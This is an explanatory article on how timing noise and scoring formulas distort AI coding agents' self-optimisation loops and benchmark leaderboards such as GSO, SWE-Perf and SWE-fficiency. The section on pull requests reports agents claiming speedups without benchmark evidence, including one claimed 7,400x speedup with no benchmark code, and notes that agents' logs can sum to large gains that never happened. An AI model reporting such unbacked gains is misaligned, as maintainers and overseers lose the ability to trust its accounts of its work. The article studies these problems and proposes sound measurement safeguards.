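Hu and Tang tested language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of questions. In one experiment, which started from instructions that already worked well, the reported gain on a question-sorting task averaged 12.5 percentage points with 16 questions, but accuracy on unseen questions fell by 2.2 points. With 256 questions, the reported gain was 5.4 points and the real gain was 4.3. These errors come from small samples of questions, not from timing, but selecting versions by noisy timings exaggerates gains in the same way.

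The winner's curse is small when noise is small compared with the gains. In *KernelShift*, repeat timings of the same code differed by only 0.2%, and the selected kernels' speedups changed by a median of about 1% when measured again on new instances.

Selection also favours edits that make running times more erratic. A worthless edit with 2% noise appears at least 4% faster in about 2% of timings, but one with 4% noise does so in 16%. Optimised code can be much noisier than the original. For one program that Liu and colleagues timed repeatedly, the typical coefficient of variation on a given input was 3.5% for the baseline and 34% for the optimised version.

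### How many accepted edits are empty

A significance test limits how often a worthless edit passes, but not what share of the accepted edits are worthless. Suppose 5 of 30 edits are useful. A test with a 5% false-positive rate and 50% power (the probability of detecting a useful edit) accepts, on average, 2.5 of the useful edits and 1.25 of the 25 worthless ones. A third of the edits the agent accepts are therefore worthless.

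In general, with *U* useful and *W* worthless edits:

empty share = (*W* × false-positive rate) / (*W* × false-positive rate + *U* × power)

The table shows variations of this example. They all assume that each useful edit makes the program 3.3% faster, that a single run has 2% noise, and that the agent knows the baseline exactly.

| Useful edits among 30 | Rule for keeping an edit | Useful edits kept | Worthless edits kept | Empty share |
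|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One run, keep anything faster | 4.75 | 12.5 | 72% |
| 5 | One run, 5% test | 2.5 | 1.25 | 33% |
| 5 | Four runs, 5% test | 4.75 | 1.25 | 21% |
| 1 | One run, 5% test | 0.5 | 1.45 | 74% |

The last row resembles the later part of a session, when the agent has already found the easy improvements. *Rehearse* (2026) analysed logs of agents trying to improve a metric. The share of edits that improved it fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards, and the average gain from successful edits fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. On a noisy metric, about half of worthless edits would appear to improve it, so a 43% success rate is weak evidence that the late edits helped.

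In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) renamed a variable in the training code of a small language model, a change that could not affect the score. They then made 20 comparisons, each between one run of the new code and one run of the old. The renamed version scored better in 8 of the 20.

Real tests can also be less strict than they appear. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes agents that spent 12 days speeding up three routines on a shared AI chip. Late in the run, the system accepted an edit only after comparing it with the current best version in up to 11 pairs of runs. The threshold would give a false-positive rate of 5% with many runs, but the true rate was 7–9% with 5 to 11 pairs. If all the edits in the system's 174 tests had been worthless, about 12 to 16 would have passed. The option to stop a test early added to the error,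 so the system also required a gain of at least 0.5%.

### When a lucky timing becomes the baseline

Many agents compare each new edit with the best result so far. If that result was a lucky measurement, the standard for later edits rises even though the code hasn't become faster.

Suppose a program takes 10.0 seconds, and an edit that does nothing happens to be timed at 9.6 seconds. The agent keeps the edit and stores 9.6 seconds as the new baseline. The next edit makes the program 3% faster, so it should take 9.7 seconds, which looks slower than the baseline. With 2% noise, the agent has only about a 30% chance of keeping this edit. If the agent timed the current version again instead of using the stored number, the chance would be about 86%.

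Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". In their experiments, the measured gains from edits that replaced an earlier winner were inflated less than the researchers' model predicted. This is consistent with a lucky winner raising the standard for later edits, but they did not test the cause directly.

Timing the current version again keeps the stored record from blocking useful edits, but it also lets more worthless ones through. Suppose an agent tries 30 worthless edits and keeps any that looks faster. If it compares each one with the stored record, it accepts only about three, because the record gets harder to beat as it improves. If it times both versions once in every round, it accepts about 15.

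Theorists have studied the same choice in evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a solution and keep the better version. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) re-evaluates the current solution in each round, so one lucky score can't keep it in place for long. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) found that a simple algorithm handles noise better if it keeps the first score, because re-evaluation can make the search impractically slow even at a low noise rate. These results concern artificial problems with a different kind of noise. For an agent, re-timing the baseline works best when a change must also be faster in more than one run to be accepted.

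### Stopping early, selective re-runs and adding up gains

An agent may keep timing an edit until the result looks good and then stop. Each time it checks the data, it could mistake noise for an improvement. If the agent applies a 5% significance test after each of five equal batches of runs and stops at the first significant difference, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%.

Re-running only disappointing results has a similar effect. An agent that sees a slow timing may suspect that the machine was busy and try again, but accept a fast timing as it is. If an edit that doesn't affect speed gets up to three attempts at a 5% test, it passes 14% of the time. If it only has to beat the original code's timing once in those three attempts, it passes 88% of the time. A single fast run also misled an agent in Tan and colleagues' BOXBOX study.

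*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes the usual "keep it if the score went up" rule as a long series of uncorrected tests. In experiments where agents edited their own prompts and no real gain was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 spurious changes per run. *PACE* replaces it with a betting test that stays valid no matter when the agent stops. Adapted to timing, the test would start with one unit of money and, before each paired run of the old and new versions, bet half its current total that the new version will be faster. It would accept the new version once the total reached 20 units, which takes eight pairs if the new version wins every one. If the two versions are equally fast, the bets are fair, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%.

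The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so 30 worthless edits could still produce up to 1.5 false acceptances on average. The test can also miss part of a small gain. In one experiment, *PACE* gained 14 percentage points and the usual rule gained 18, although 17% of the changes it accepted were false.

Adding up gains that the agent measured separately makes the error larger. In the example where the agent timed both versions in every round, each of the 15 worthless edits it accepted would appear to make the program 2.3% faster on average. The gains in the log would add up to about 34%, even though the program's speed hadn't changed.

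Selection also inflates the useful edits. Zanolini and Le give the average measured gain of an edit that passes a threshold *t*:

average measured gain = true gain + *s* × φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*)), where *z* = (*t* − true gain) / *s*

Here *s* is the noise of the comparison, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. In the example with 5 useful edits, one run each and a 5% test, the accepted useful edits appear 4.9% faster instead of 3.3%, and the accepted worthless ones appear 4.1% faster. On average, the measured gains add up to about 17%, while the real total is 8%. Zanolini and Le found a similar ratio when they simulated a contest that paid for improvements to a model. The gains measured in the deciding runs totalled 6,974 units, but the true gains were 3,194.

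Companies that test changes on their customers have the same problem. *MUSE* (2025) describes how Lee and Shen showed in 2018 that adding up the effects of only the statistically significant experiments can inflate the total. Even accurately measured gains may not add up, because two edits can save the same time, or one may help only after another has been made, as in Liu and colleagues' program.

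### Useful edits that the agent discards

In the example with 50% power, the agent also discards half of the useful edits. These errors are harder to notice, because the agent removes the edits from the code and may note that the ideas don't work.

Small gains are the hardest to distinguish from noise. Ten edits that each make a program 1% faster would together make it about 10% faster, but a single run with 2% noise can't reliably identify any of them. At that noise level, the agent needs about 50 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% gain with a 5% false-positive rate. For a 0.3% gain, the late average in *Rehearse*, it needs about 550.

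A high threshold prevents false acceptances but makes this problem worse. Chun's system originally required a gain of at least 3%. Most single changes gained less, between 1.5% and 3% on the largest routine, so few passed. Chun later replaced the threshold with repeated comparisons that let small improvements accumulate.

The new test still gave agents poor information about failures, because it labelled an edit "flat" whether the edit had no effect or made the program slower. Of 110 flat results, 19 would have met the test's threshold if the test had applied it to slowdowns too, compared with the 9 to 14 that Chun expected by chance. Four of the 19 were so far below zero that noise could not plausibly explain them.

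### What agents report in pull requests

An agent proposes a change to a public project by opening a pull request, which describes the change and asks the maintainers to merge it. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*, Peng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared 324 performance pull requests by agents with 83 by people. They excluded 50 that made no meaningful difference to performance and looked for evidence in the rest.

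| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests examined | 280 | 77 |
| Reported any validation | 128 (45.7%) | 49 (63.6%) |
| Of those, relied on reasoning about the code | 67.2% | 44.9% |
| Of those, reported a benchmark | 25% | 49% |

About 11% of all the agents' pull requests reported a benchmark, compared with 31% of those written by people. One agent claimed a 7,400× speedup without including any benchmark code.

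The study counts only what authors reported, so an agent may have run benchmarks without mentioning them. Two language models classified most of the evidence, and a manual check of cases where they agreed found errors in 7% to 10% of them. The comparison may also be uneven because the agents' pull requests came from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, while people's pull requests came from projects with at least 500.

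A larger follow-up suggests that agents have since caught up with people. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,130 pull requests from agents and 1,130 from people, up to June 2026, with the same popularity threshold for both groups. Agents reported validation in 82.3% of cases and people in 80.6%. Over the whole period, benchmarks were the main evidence in 46.1% of the agents' validated pull requests and 57.2% of the people's, but by the second quarter of 2026 the figures were 60.1% for agents and 58.7% for people.

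A performance claim can be unreliable even when the pull request reports a benchmark. Only about half of the validated pull requests in either group contained a performance figure that the researchers' software could find. The researchers didn't rerun any benchmarks, and they warn that agents may have learned to imitate the form of human reports. Neither study counted how many edits an agent had tried before it opened the pull request. Without that count, a maintainer can't tell how much of a 3% gain could come from choosing the attempt with the luckiest measurement.

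### When a noisy search still makes progress

A search can still make progress when it accepts many worthless edits, because they don't slow the program down and later useful edits still help. Sun, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) with a language model that repeatedly edited a classification program. In every round, a simple rule kept the candidate with the largest measured gain. Over 30 runs, 75 of the accepted changes, nearly 20%, brought no real improvement. Accuracy still rose by 7.04 percentage points on average, compared with 7.02 for the researchers' own method, which made no false acceptances. A much stricter correction for the number of tests also avoided false acceptances but gained only 2.35 points.

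The careful method reached the same accuracy with about 3 changes per run instead of 13, which leaves less code to review. Hu and Tang likewise found that none of their stricter rules beat simple acceptance over whole runs. Chun's agents made three routines 9.3 times as fast on average despite the flaws in the test, because their largest gains far exceeded the noise.

This kind of progress requires errors that affect both versions equally and average out. Training on noisy timings, as Chambon and colleagues did, has the same requirement. Errors from a machine change or a harness bug don't meet it. Even two machines of the same model can give different results. *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) found that one configuration of a program that serves language models gave a 1.174× speedup on one machine and 1.005× on another of the same model.

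The agent must also propose enough useful edits, and their gains must be large enough compared with the noise. Suppose every edit makes the program 0.5% slower and the agent times both versions once, with 2% noise. It accepts 43% of the edits. After 30 attempts the program is about 6% slower, but the logged gains add up to about 27%.

Retesting apparent winners with fresh runs of both versions removes many of the lucky ones. The decision should depend only on the new runs, since averaging them with the old ones keeps part of the luck. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) does this for control software whose results vary with a random seed. The system first measures how much the results vary without any edit, then credits the best result only if its gain on new seeds exceeds that variation.

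Even when a search improves the code, the total gain it measures can be wrong, so the final version needs a fresh comparison with the original. Hu and Tang tested the equivalent for their instruction-writing models by scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that the search had never used. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 to 5.7 percentage points. That error was still as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

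## What noise does to published scores of coding agents

An agent's published score depends on the judge's timings and on the formula that combines results from many tasks into one number. That formula can magnify a few bad results. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues audited GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, three benchmarks in which agents try to speed up real open-source projects.

### How the three benchmarks score an agent

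Each task starts from an optimisation that a project's developers made, known as the reference patch. The agent receives the code from before that change, and the benchmark times the agent's version.

For *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find such changes and write performance tests for them. They kept changes that made several tests clearly faster, then selected 102 tasks by hand. The agent sees one test, and the judge runs all of them. An agent solves a task if its code is correct and runs at least 95% as fast as the reference patch. Its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

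The 5% margin gives some protection against noise. If an agent's code is exactly as fast as the reference patch, and the measured ratio between them has a standard deviation of 3%, the agent fails about one time in 20. Without the margin, it would fail half the time.

*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses much shorter tests, averaging 0.28 seconds. They are the projects' existing unit tests, which developers write to check correctness. The judge runs each test 20 times on the old and new code and removes outliers. It then reduces the old times by 1%, 2%, 3% and so on until a Mann–Whitney test no longer shows that the new code is faster. The largest reduction that passes is the unit test's score. If a unit test took about 1.00 seconds before and 0.90 after, with little noise, it would score about 9%. A unit test qualifies for the benchmark only if the reference patch scores more than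 5% on it.

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate workload by hand for each of the 498 tasks in *SWE-FFICIENCY*. The workloads take 4.5 seconds on average. A task's score is the agent's speedup divided by the reference patch's, so an agent that achieves 1.2× where the reference patch achieves 5× scores 0.24.

### Replaying 740 reference patches

Chen and colleagues replayed every reference patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for a total of 12 replays per patch. The machines had Intel and AMD processors that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. The researchers checked whether each patch still beat the original code and still met the rule that had qualified its task for the benchmark.

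| Benchmark | What the reference patch must achieve | Faster than the original code in all 12 replays | Met the rule in all 12 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | At least 1.2× on every selected test | 91 of 102 | 39 of 102 |
| SWE-Perf | A score above 5% on every selected test | 48 of 140 | 11 of 140 |
| SWE-fficiency | A saving of more than two standard deviations | 470 of 498 | 411 of 498 |

Six tasks, four in GSO and two in SWE-Perf, did not run properly in every replay, and the table counts them as failures. Three lacked data or software they needed.

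Requiring a patch to pass all 12 replays is strict. If the replays were independent, a patch with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may undercount usable tasks. The counts also don't distinguish patches that failed because of one unlucky run from those that failed because one of the processors gains little from the optimisation.

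GSO's count is low largely because its rule is demanding. In 52 of its tasks, the reference patch beat the original code in every replay but missed the required speedup (1.2×, or 1.1× for some tasks with few tests) at least once. A patch that reliably saved 5% of the running time would always fail this rule, but it would pass SWE-fficiency's if repeated timings varied by only 1%. The audit therefore doesn't show that GSO's timings are less reliable than SWE-fficiency's.

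Shetty and colleagues compare agents with the reference patch because raw speedups differ between machines. GSO's scores stayed the same on the three machine configurations they tried. But the comparison works only if the reference patch is a real improvement on the judge's machine. If it makes the code less than about 5% faster there, the unmodified code also meets the 95% criterion as the paper defines it. This probably affects few GSO tasks, since only seven of the patches that ran were ever slower than the original code.

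### Why SWE-Perf did worst with the steadiest results

SWE-Perf's results varied least between replays, but its reference patches produced almost no gain to detect.

| Benchmark | Median change in running time | Median standard deviation across replays | Deviation divided by change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | −54.2% | 3.81 points | 0.07 |
| SWE-Perf | −0.03% | 1.41 points | 43 |
| SWE-fficiency | −56.0% | 2.41 points | 0.04 |

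A typical GSO reference patch makes the code about 2.2 times as fast, so a variation of four percentage points hardly matters. In SWE-Perf, 101 of the 138 tasks that ran had a median change within five points of zero, and a variation of one or two points can erase a gain that small or turn it into a loss.

The SWE-Perf figures aren't fully comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues used the benchmark's own score as the change in running time. That score, defined by He and colleagues, is deliberately conservative and falls to zero when the test can't confirm a gain. Using it may have reduced both the measured change and its variation.

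Still, every reference patch had scored above 5% when He and colleagues built the benchmark. The gains probably disappeared partly because unit tests make poor workloads. A 5% gain on a 0.28-second test is 14 milliseconds, about a quarter of the offset between the two states of Chambon and colleagues' servers.

The winner's curse may also have contributed. He and colleagues first ran each version three times and looked for unit tests that took at least 30% less time after a developer's change. Some projects have more than 200,000 unit tests, so noise alone could produce many candidates. Of the 1,696 candidate tasks, only 140 passed a second check with 20 runs. That check removes much of the effect of random noise, but it doesn't remove a systematic shift in the timings.

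He and colleagues chose tests on which the reference patches had done well, which favours those patches over the agents' patches in the published results. The reference patches save 10.85% of the running time on average, compared with 2.26% for the best agent. Part of this gap between agents and human experts may come from the choice of tests.

### How a few tasks can decide a ranking

Even perfect timings would leave some rankings fragile, because of how SWE-fficiency combines its tasks. It uses the harmonic mean, which gives low values the most weight:

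score = *N* / Σ [1 / max(*r*, 0.001)]

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *r* is the agent's speedup on a task divided by the reference patch's. With the floor of 0.001, any one task can add at most 1,000 to the sum.

Suppose agent A matches the reference patch's speedup on 497 of the 498 tasks and gets the floor value of 0.001 on the last one. The reciprocals sum to 497 + 1,000 = 1,497, so A's score is 498/1,497, or 0.33. Agent B achieves half the reference speedup on every task. Its reciprocals sum to 996, so its score is 498/996, or 0.50, and it ranks above A.

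A failed patch counts as no speedup, so the penalty for failing grows with the speedup the reference patch achieved. Failing a task adds 1.5 to the sum if the reference speedup was 1.5×, and 700 if it was 700×. The largest reference speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000×.

Chen and colleagues examined eight agents that had public results on both GSO and SWE-fficiency by the end of April 2026. All used the OpenHands scaffold, with different models. In SWE-fficiency, each agent's ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of its sum. Claude Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task, which made up 33.6% of its sum. Matching the reference patch on that task would have raised the agent's score from 0.225 to about 0.34.

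The last column below shows the results when the researchers raise the floor to 0.5, so that no task can add more than 2 to the sum.

| Model | GSO score | SWE-fficiency score | SWE-fficiency with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 0.944 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.904 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.888 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116 | 0.767 |
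| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 0.106 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.613 |

The two official leaderboards order 9 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight agents differently. GPT-5, for example, is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. Raising the floor to 0.5 changes the SWE-fficiency rank of six agents and reverses 8 of the 28 pairs. Chen and colleagues use this floor to show how much the order depends on the penalty for one bad task, and they don't propose it as the correct value.

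The scoring rule explains only part of the disagreement between the leaderboards. If both benchmarks use GSO's pass-or-fail rule, the number of disagreements falls from 9 to 6, and if both use the harmonic mean, it rises to 11. The rest of the disagreement comes from the different tasks and from chance. GSO has so few tasks that a single one can affect the ranking, since GPT-5.2 solved one more than Claude Opus 4.5.

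Ma and colleagues defend the harmonic mean as the right average for speedup ratios. To test whether timing noise affects the score, they evaluated the same patches three times on one type of machine, giving each task its own processor cores, and the scores changed by less than 1%. They conclude that differences in ranking reflect "genuine capability gaps and not measurement noise".

The test supports only the narrower conclusion that repeated timing on that hardware hardly changes the score. In the stability test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.048, GPT-5 Mini 0.021 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.008. On the paper's leaderboard, the same three models with the same scaffold scored 0.024, 0.039 and 0.041, which reverses their order. Timing noise of under 1% can't explain this, but different patches or a different version of the scoring code could. Because the score is a harmonic mean, changed results on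 a few tasks would be enough to reverse the order.

Timing errors will matter more as agents get closer to the reference patches. For each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that stayed valid in every replay, Chen and colleagues took the best of ten public submissions. These submissions matched or beat the reference patch on 384 tasks and typically reached 85% to 88% of its speedup on the other 66. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best of ten noisy results favours submissions that timing errors made look faster (the winner's curse).

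### "Faster" solutions that run no faster

Benchmarks of single functions have the same problem as SWE-Perf. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed 1,538 tasks from EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and one that is supposed to be faster. The researchers ran each solution 30 times with the benchmarks' own tests, on a desktop computer with no other programs running. The benchmarks run each solution one to six times.

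Of the 1,538 supposedly faster solutions, only 94 (6.11%) were significantly faster at the 5% level. Chance doesn't explain these results, although about 77 solutions would pass the test even if the two in every pair were equally fast. With 30 runs each, a false positive would usually show a small or medium effect on the researchers' scale, but 92 of the 94 effects were large.

If the remaining pairs were all ties, about 70 should have passed by chance with a small or medium effect. Only two did, which suggests that they aren't all ties and that many of the "faster" solutions were probably slower. Le and colleagues also count a solution as not significantly faster if it fails tests that the ordinary solution passes, or if any run times out.

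EffiBench supplies 1,000 of the tasks, and its supposedly faster solutions came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model. Leaving out EffiBench hardly changes the result, since 7.1% of the solutions in the other three benchmarks were significantly faster.

The researchers then compared the code by hand in 308 of the tasks without a significant gain. In 99 of them, the "faster" solution contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those 99 the two programs were identical. One Mercury solution only reorders some conditions, and Le and colleagues attribute its apparent speed to noise.

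The other 209 solutions used a better algorithm or data structure, but the test inputs were too small to show the benefit. In one Enamel task, a program checks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three, while the faster one needs only pairs. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, so the ordinary solution makes at most 20 checks and the faster one at most 14. With 1,000 numbers, the ordinary solution would make up to 166 million checks and the faster one up to 500,000.

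Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 tasks that had shown no significant gain, leaving out the 99 with no meaningful improvement. The new tests revealed significant gains in 24% or 25% of these tasks, depending on which model wrote the tests.

### Separating timing error from the agent's luck

Even when the score doesn't depend on timing, it also varies because the agent makes different edits on each attempt at a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes. A single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they chose.

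In November 2026 Liu and colleagues tried to separate this variation from measurement error in Accelerate Bench. The benchmark's score is the average share of the baseline running time that an agent saves, so a correct 2× speedup on a task scores 50% and an incorrect program scores 0%. They ran two agents three times each on the 32 tasks, then froze the final programs and had the judge score each one twice more. Any difference between these two scores comes from the judging, while differences between independent runs also reflect variation in the agent's search.

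| | GPT-6 Astra | Hy4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Programs judged again | 96 | 77 |
| Standard deviation of the score between judgements | 1.45 points | 1.57 points |
| Standard deviation of the score between independent runs | 2.48 points | 4.42 points |
| Programs whose correctness result changed | 3 | 7 |

Because variances add, the share of the variance between runs that comes from judging is the ratio of the squared standard deviations. For GPT-6 Astra, this is (1.45/2.48)², or about one third, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 3.30. The share cannot exceed 1, because the variation between runs includes the judging error. The interval therefore mainly shows that three runs are too few to estimate the share reliably. The same calculation for Hy4-Preview gives about one eighth.

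The judging error includes more than timing. Seven programs produced numbers that were accurate enough in one judgement but not in the other, and three failed to run in one of the two. The inputs often differ between judgements, so a program close to the permitted error can pass one and fail the other. For a program with a 2× speedup, such a change moves the agent's overall score by about 1.6 points.

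On the machine that produced the published scores, timing error alone gave scores standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.6 points. If every program's speedup varied by only the typical 3%, the overall score would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points. A few programs with much less stable times probably account for most of the timing error.

Noise can also raise a score. The benchmark's unmodified programs scored 0.40% instead of zero. A program that appears slower than the baseline earns zero, not a negative score, so unlucky timings don't offset the points gained from lucky ones.

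Most of the published ranking is therefore uncertain. GPT-6 Astra scored 47.2% and Hy4-Preview 45.2%, a gap smaller than the variation between either agent's own runs. Liu and colleagues warn that single runs can't rank agents a few points apart. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4%, and its lead is much more secure. The researchers resampled the tasks to test how much the result depended on them, and the 95% intervals for its lead over each agent that used another company's model all had lower ends of at least 13.4 points.

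### Resource limits are a different problem

The computer an agent works on can also determine whether it finishes a task. Agents need memory to install software, build code and run tests, and a container may shut down if it exceeds its memory limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a post from February 2026, describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks agents solve from the command line. The company ran the same Claude model and scaffold with six resource settings, ranging from a strict limit at the benchmark's recommended amounts to no limit.

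Infrastructure errors stopped 5.8% of attempts under the strict limit, because even a brief rise in memory use could shut down a container. Without a limit, they stopped 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

Preventing crashes explains only part of this gain. Allowing three times the recommended resources reduced the errors to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't change significantly, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced the errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the success rate rose by almost 4 points. With more memory, agents could use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large libraries. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science tools and run out of memory before they write any code, while others write the mathematics themselves and need far less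 memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points between agents unless readers know that the resource settings match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to choose new resource limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with generous resources and chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Agents now have eight hours per task, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

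Resource settings can also change the measured speed of optimised code. In one Accelerate Bench run, an agent's parallel version of Palabos, a fluid simulation, based its default thread count on the host machine's 192 processors, although the benchmark gives each task only four to eight cores. The program took 11 minutes to run, compared with 1.5 seconds when it used four threads.

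## Comparing two versions fairly on a noisy machine

An agent or judge that times code on a rented machine can't stop other customers' programs from disturbing the result, but a careful procedure can make those disturbances affect both versions alike. The procedure below combines safeguards from research on cloud benchmarking with some that agent benchmarks already use.

1. Record the processor model, the boot identifier, and the versions of the kernel, compiler and libraries with every result. This exposes comparisons between different machines.
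2. Run an A/A test, which times two identical copies of the program as if they differed. It shows how large a difference can appear from nothing.
3. Build both versions from scratch with the same compiler and settings. Otherwise leftover files or different build options can pass for an effect of the edit.
4. Run each version at least once without recording the time, so that the recorded runs don't include one-off costs such as loading files from disk.
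5. Time the versions in rounds on the same machine. Each round runs both versions once, in random order, and starts a fresh process for each. Slow changes in the machine's speed then affect both versions about equally, and neither can reuse results that an earlier run left in memory.
6. Check the output of every run, so that a crash or skipped work can't count as a speedup.
7. Compare the medians, which a few slow runs barely affect, and the spread, which shows whether the edit made running times steadier or more erratic.
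8. Apply a significance test to a number of runs chosen in advance. This limits the risk of mistaking random noise for a gain.
9. Keep the edit only if the gain exceeds a minimum set beforehand, such as 1%. A smaller gain may not justify more complicated code, and a lucky memory layout could explain it.
10. Time the winner again and judge it only by the new runs, then repeat the comparison on a second machine. The new runs remove the luck that helped the edit win, and the second machine shows whether the gain depends on one processor.

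The right warm-up depends on how people use the program. A server runs for days, so its slow first minute hardly matters, but a command-line tool starts afresh each time, and a warm-up inside the process would hide a delay that users experience. SWE-fficiency imposes no general warm-up and keeps whatever the developer's original timing script did, because the project's maintainers accepted the change based on that measurement.

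On the second machine, the agent should time both versions again and compare the speedup with the one from the first machine, because raw times from different machines are not comparable. *Is Big Data Performance Reproducible in Modern Cloud Networks?* (2019) makes this point about network-heavy programs on different clouds, but recommends running the same experiment on several clouds to see how much the result depends on the provider. Other researchers need a description of the machine for the same reason, and *A Multi-faceted Analysis of the Performance Variability of Virtual Machines* (2023) includes it among its reporting principles, along with repetition, random order and a statistical evaluation.

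### What an A/A test can and can't catch

Liu and colleagues ran a kind of A/A test when they submitted unmodified programs to their judge. An agent can do the same before its first edit, using the full procedure it will later use for real comparisons. The largest difference measured across several such tests is a practical estimate of the smallest gain the agent can trust.

A/A tests also check the procedure. At the 5% level, about one in 20 should give a significant difference. Four or more in 20 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so that many suggests a fault in the procedure. For example, the input may always be in memory already when the second copy runs.

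If a script always runs the baseline, even when the agent selects another version, it will pass every A/A test. To catch this bug, the agent needs a version with a known difference in speed. Scherer's one-second pause shows whether the script times the right program, and a smaller pause shows whether it can detect a small effect. If the agent adds 0.2 seconds to a 10-second program, the script should report a slowdown of about 2%.

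### Why the versions should alternate

Many experiments time all the runs of one version and then all the runs of the other. Abedi and Brecht (2017), in *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments*, tested this practice on month-long records of benchmarks that other researchers had run every hour on Amazon machines. They labelled 20 consecutive results from one benchmark "A" and the next 20 "B". This comparison showed differences of up to 38% between the identical systems, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

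The records date from 2010, and 20 hourly runs cover most of a day, so an agent that finishes a comparison in ten minutes should see less drift. But a five-minute disturbance could still distort that comparison in the same way by affecting nearly all the runs of one version and none of the other.

Strict alternation can also be unfair when the interference is periodic. If each run takes 10 seconds and the order is always old, new, old, new, the new version starts every 20 seconds. A monitoring task that runs every 20 seconds could slow the same version each time. Abedi and Brecht found such periodic changes in the cloud records, so they recommend a new random order in each round. With that method, their comparisons were fair over the whole 30 days.

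Running both versions on the same machines also makes slowdowns easier to detect. Laaber, Scheuner and Leitner (2019), in *Software Microbenchmarking in the Cloud*, ran 19 short benchmarks from four Java and Go projects on Amazon, Google and Microsoft machines and on one dedicated server. They counted a slowdown as detectable if a test found it 95% of the time with at most 5% false positives. When the two versions ran on separate sets of 20 machines, no slowdown was detectable for about a fifth of the combinations of benchmark and machine type. When both versions ran on the same machines, some slowdown was detectable for every combination with ten or more machines.

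Even then, a slowdown often had to be large to be detected. With 20 machines, 77% to 83% of the combinations could detect a slowdown of less than 10%. Comparisons on a single machine produced many false positives. An agent that rents one virtual machine and looks for a 2% gain therefore has to know how noisy its benchmark is.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Agents often produce gains of only a few per cent. *FORMULACODE*, a benchmark by Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026), tests how well agents speed up scientific Python projects. The seven combinations of agent and model in its main test had average speedups of 1.03× to 1.10×. In the small sample of results on the FormulaCode website, 75% to 80% of the timed workloads sped up by less than 10%.

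Suppose a program's running time has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 5%, and an agent wants to detect a 2% change. If it runs each version *n* times and the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

SE = CV × √(2/*n*)

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the measured effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass the test 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true effect must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

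*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (CV / effect)² = 2 × 7.84 × (5/2)² = 98

To detect a 2% change, the agent needs about 98 runs of each version, or 196 in total. For a 10-second program, that takes 33 minutes. Halving the size of the change quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a 1% change would take 392 runs of each version. With only five runs of each, the smallest change the agent could reliably detect is about 9%.

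Pairing can reduce the number of runs. If both runs in a round meet the same conditions, their times rise and fall together, and much of the noise disappears when the agent subtracts one from the other. With a correlation ρ between the two times, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of CV × √(2(1 − ρ)), and

pairs = 2 × (1 − ρ) × 7.84 × (CV / effect)²

| Correlation within a pair | Pairs needed |
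|---|---|
| −0.2 | 118 |
| 0 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

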